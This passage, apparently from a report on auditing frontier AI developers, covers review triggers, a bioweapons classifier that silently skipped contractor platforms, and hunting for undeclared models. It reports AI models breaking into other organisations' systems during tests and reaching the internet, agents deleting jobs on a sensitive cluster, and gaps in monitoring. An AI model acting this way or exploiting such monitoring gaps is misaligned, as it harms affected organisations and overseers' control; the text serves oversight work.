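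Reward definitions, architecture and working methods for bypassing the safeguards should usually stay confidential. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials and the experts they use to protect trade secrets, including source code. It still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, and doesn't override duties to provide information under criminal law. In the United States, federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from public records requests.

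If reviewers find a dangerous flaw, they should tell the developer immediately and set a short deadline to fix it before they publish any details. They may also have to warn other developers if the same attack works on other models. For serious incidents, the notice should be written and dated so that there is a clear record of when the developer learned of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the European duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it.

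### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) would consider testing again after significant model updates, fine-tuning for specific domains, new tools, longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or the release of an API for customers to fine-tune the model.

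Outside developments can also make a finding out of date. If someone publishes better software for running AI agents or a new way around safeguards, a model may become more dangerous even though its developer has changed nothing.

| Change | What reviewers should repeat |
|---|---|
| New base model or long reinforcement-learning run | The whole review |
| Short fine-tuning | The training for that stage, plus tests of refusals and the most dangerous abilities |
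| New tool, longer context or customer fine-tuning | Tests of what the model can do with the new feature |
| Different filter or routing rule | Checks that the safeguards cover every route to the model |
| New outside attack or agent software | The tests that it could affect |
| Serious incident or newly discovered error | Any finding that relied on the part that failed |

Developers can easily avoid reporting a change if the trigger for reporting it is vague. According to hugobowne's *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the changed risks when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Mowshowitz describes an internal Anthropic model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, which he estimates is about a month's progress. On a test of diagnosing past problems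 in Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Whether Model 2 counts as "significantly more capable" depends on which test the developer chooses, so reviewers should agree on the tests and thresholds beforehand.

Reviewers can save a lot of work by comparing the new version with the last one they examined. Files with the same hash don't need to be read again. If tracing the original run left 20,000 relevant lines of code and only 1,000 have changed, a reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 5 hours instead of 100. But a changed setting can affect code elsewhere, so reviewers still have to trace what the changed lines affect.

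They should also compare the new version with the last one that received a full review. Suppose an increase of 5 percentage points on a hacking test triggers a new review, and the developer releases five updates that each add 2 points. If each update were compared only with the version just before it, none would trigger a review, even though together they raise the score by 10 points.

Reviewers who stay on site can see problems that a developer fixes before the final version exists. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint is not enough to find scheming, and that assessors should also examine how the developer responded to warning signs during training. For example, Anthropic used a training dataset that was meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour. Because of a bug, it also taught the model to behave badly, so Anthropic restarted training from an earlier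 point. Someone who tested only the final model would probably not have learned about the bug.

Reviewers who spend years at one company may come to share its assumptions. Bank regulators reduce this risk by rotating their resident examiners, and a government could rotate its reviewers too if it had enough of them.

### A safeguard that did not run everywhere

A finding can be wrong even if the software has not changed, because a safeguard may never have covered part of the service. Anthropic discovered a serious example in 2026. It uses classifiers, small models that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not screen any traffic on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models.

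About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted the users, and Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers. A setting meant only for internal use caused the problem by switching off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations, so the usual logs contained no sign of it.

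The Next Web reports that Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every human message from the period. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet missed, and reading the flagged transcripts could reveal only its false alarms.

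Anthropic's February report did not treat the contractor platforms as a risk. In August, Anthropic raised the report's rating from "very low" to "low". Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating as low but not negligible. Anthropic also concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

Reading the classifier's code would not have been enough to find the gap, because a setting elsewhere could stop the classifier from running even if its code were flawless and its hash matched the release list. Reviewers should list every route by which a person or program can reach the model, including contractor platforms and internal tools. They can then use each route to send a harmless test message that should trigger the classifier, and check that the service both blocks and records it.

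They can also compare the number of requests the model answered with the number the classifier screened. The contractor traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day, so the difference should have been easy to see if the total included those platforms.

Other safeguards at Anthropic had similar gaps. Filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of the training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. An employee whose AI use wasn't monitored started agents on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic found out because the agents deleted other jobs there. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says it has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

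A finding should say where the reviewers tested a safeguard. For example, "The filter blocked all 200 test requests" is incomplete if it doesn't say that all 200 went through the public API.

### Models that reviewers were never shown

Reviewers can't test the safeguards on a model they don't know about. Outsiders would struggle to find a model like Model 2. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and the public learned about it from the August report. A developer that wanted to hide such a model would leave it off the list it gave reviewers.

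The cluster's computing records can reveal a large undeclared training run but are less useful for finding a fine-tuned copy of a declared model. But the developer has to store the copy and load it onto servers before anyone can use it. Reviewers should search the storage systems for files large enough to be model weights, hash them and compare the hashes with the declared list. They can also check which models the internal servers load and which employees have permission to use those models.

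Interviews can fill some of the gaps, and the reviewers should choose whom to interview. They can ask engineers which models they used last week, what they call them, and which one they would choose for a difficult task. These questions are better than "Are there any undeclared models?", which invites a rehearsed "no". If several people mention a name that isn't on the list of declared models, the reviewers can ask for the model's files, though the name may be a nickname for a declared model.

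Whistleblowers may know about projects that leave no trace in the records available to reviewers. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised concerns about the report METR was reviewing or the documents behind it. A deceptive company could answer such a question falsely, so government reviewers should give employees a way to contact them without going through the company. EU whistleblower law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and California protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

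Small projects are less likely to leak. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden model has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 64% if 50 people know, but under 10% if only 5 do. These numbers are only illustrative because real employees influence one another, but a lack of whistleblowers is probably weak evidence that a small team has nothing to hide.

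Even an honest developer may be unable to promise that its account is complete. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, members of Congress asked whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) later complained that the company had not fully answered. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had reached the open internet. The Next Web reports that the company flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review and did not find a January incident until August.

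Reviewers should ask a senior executive to sign the list of models, with penalties for knowingly leaving one out. In their report, they should say who supplied the list, where they looked for other models and which systems they couldn't search. If they find nothing, they can report that they found no undeclared models in the places they searched, but not that none exist.
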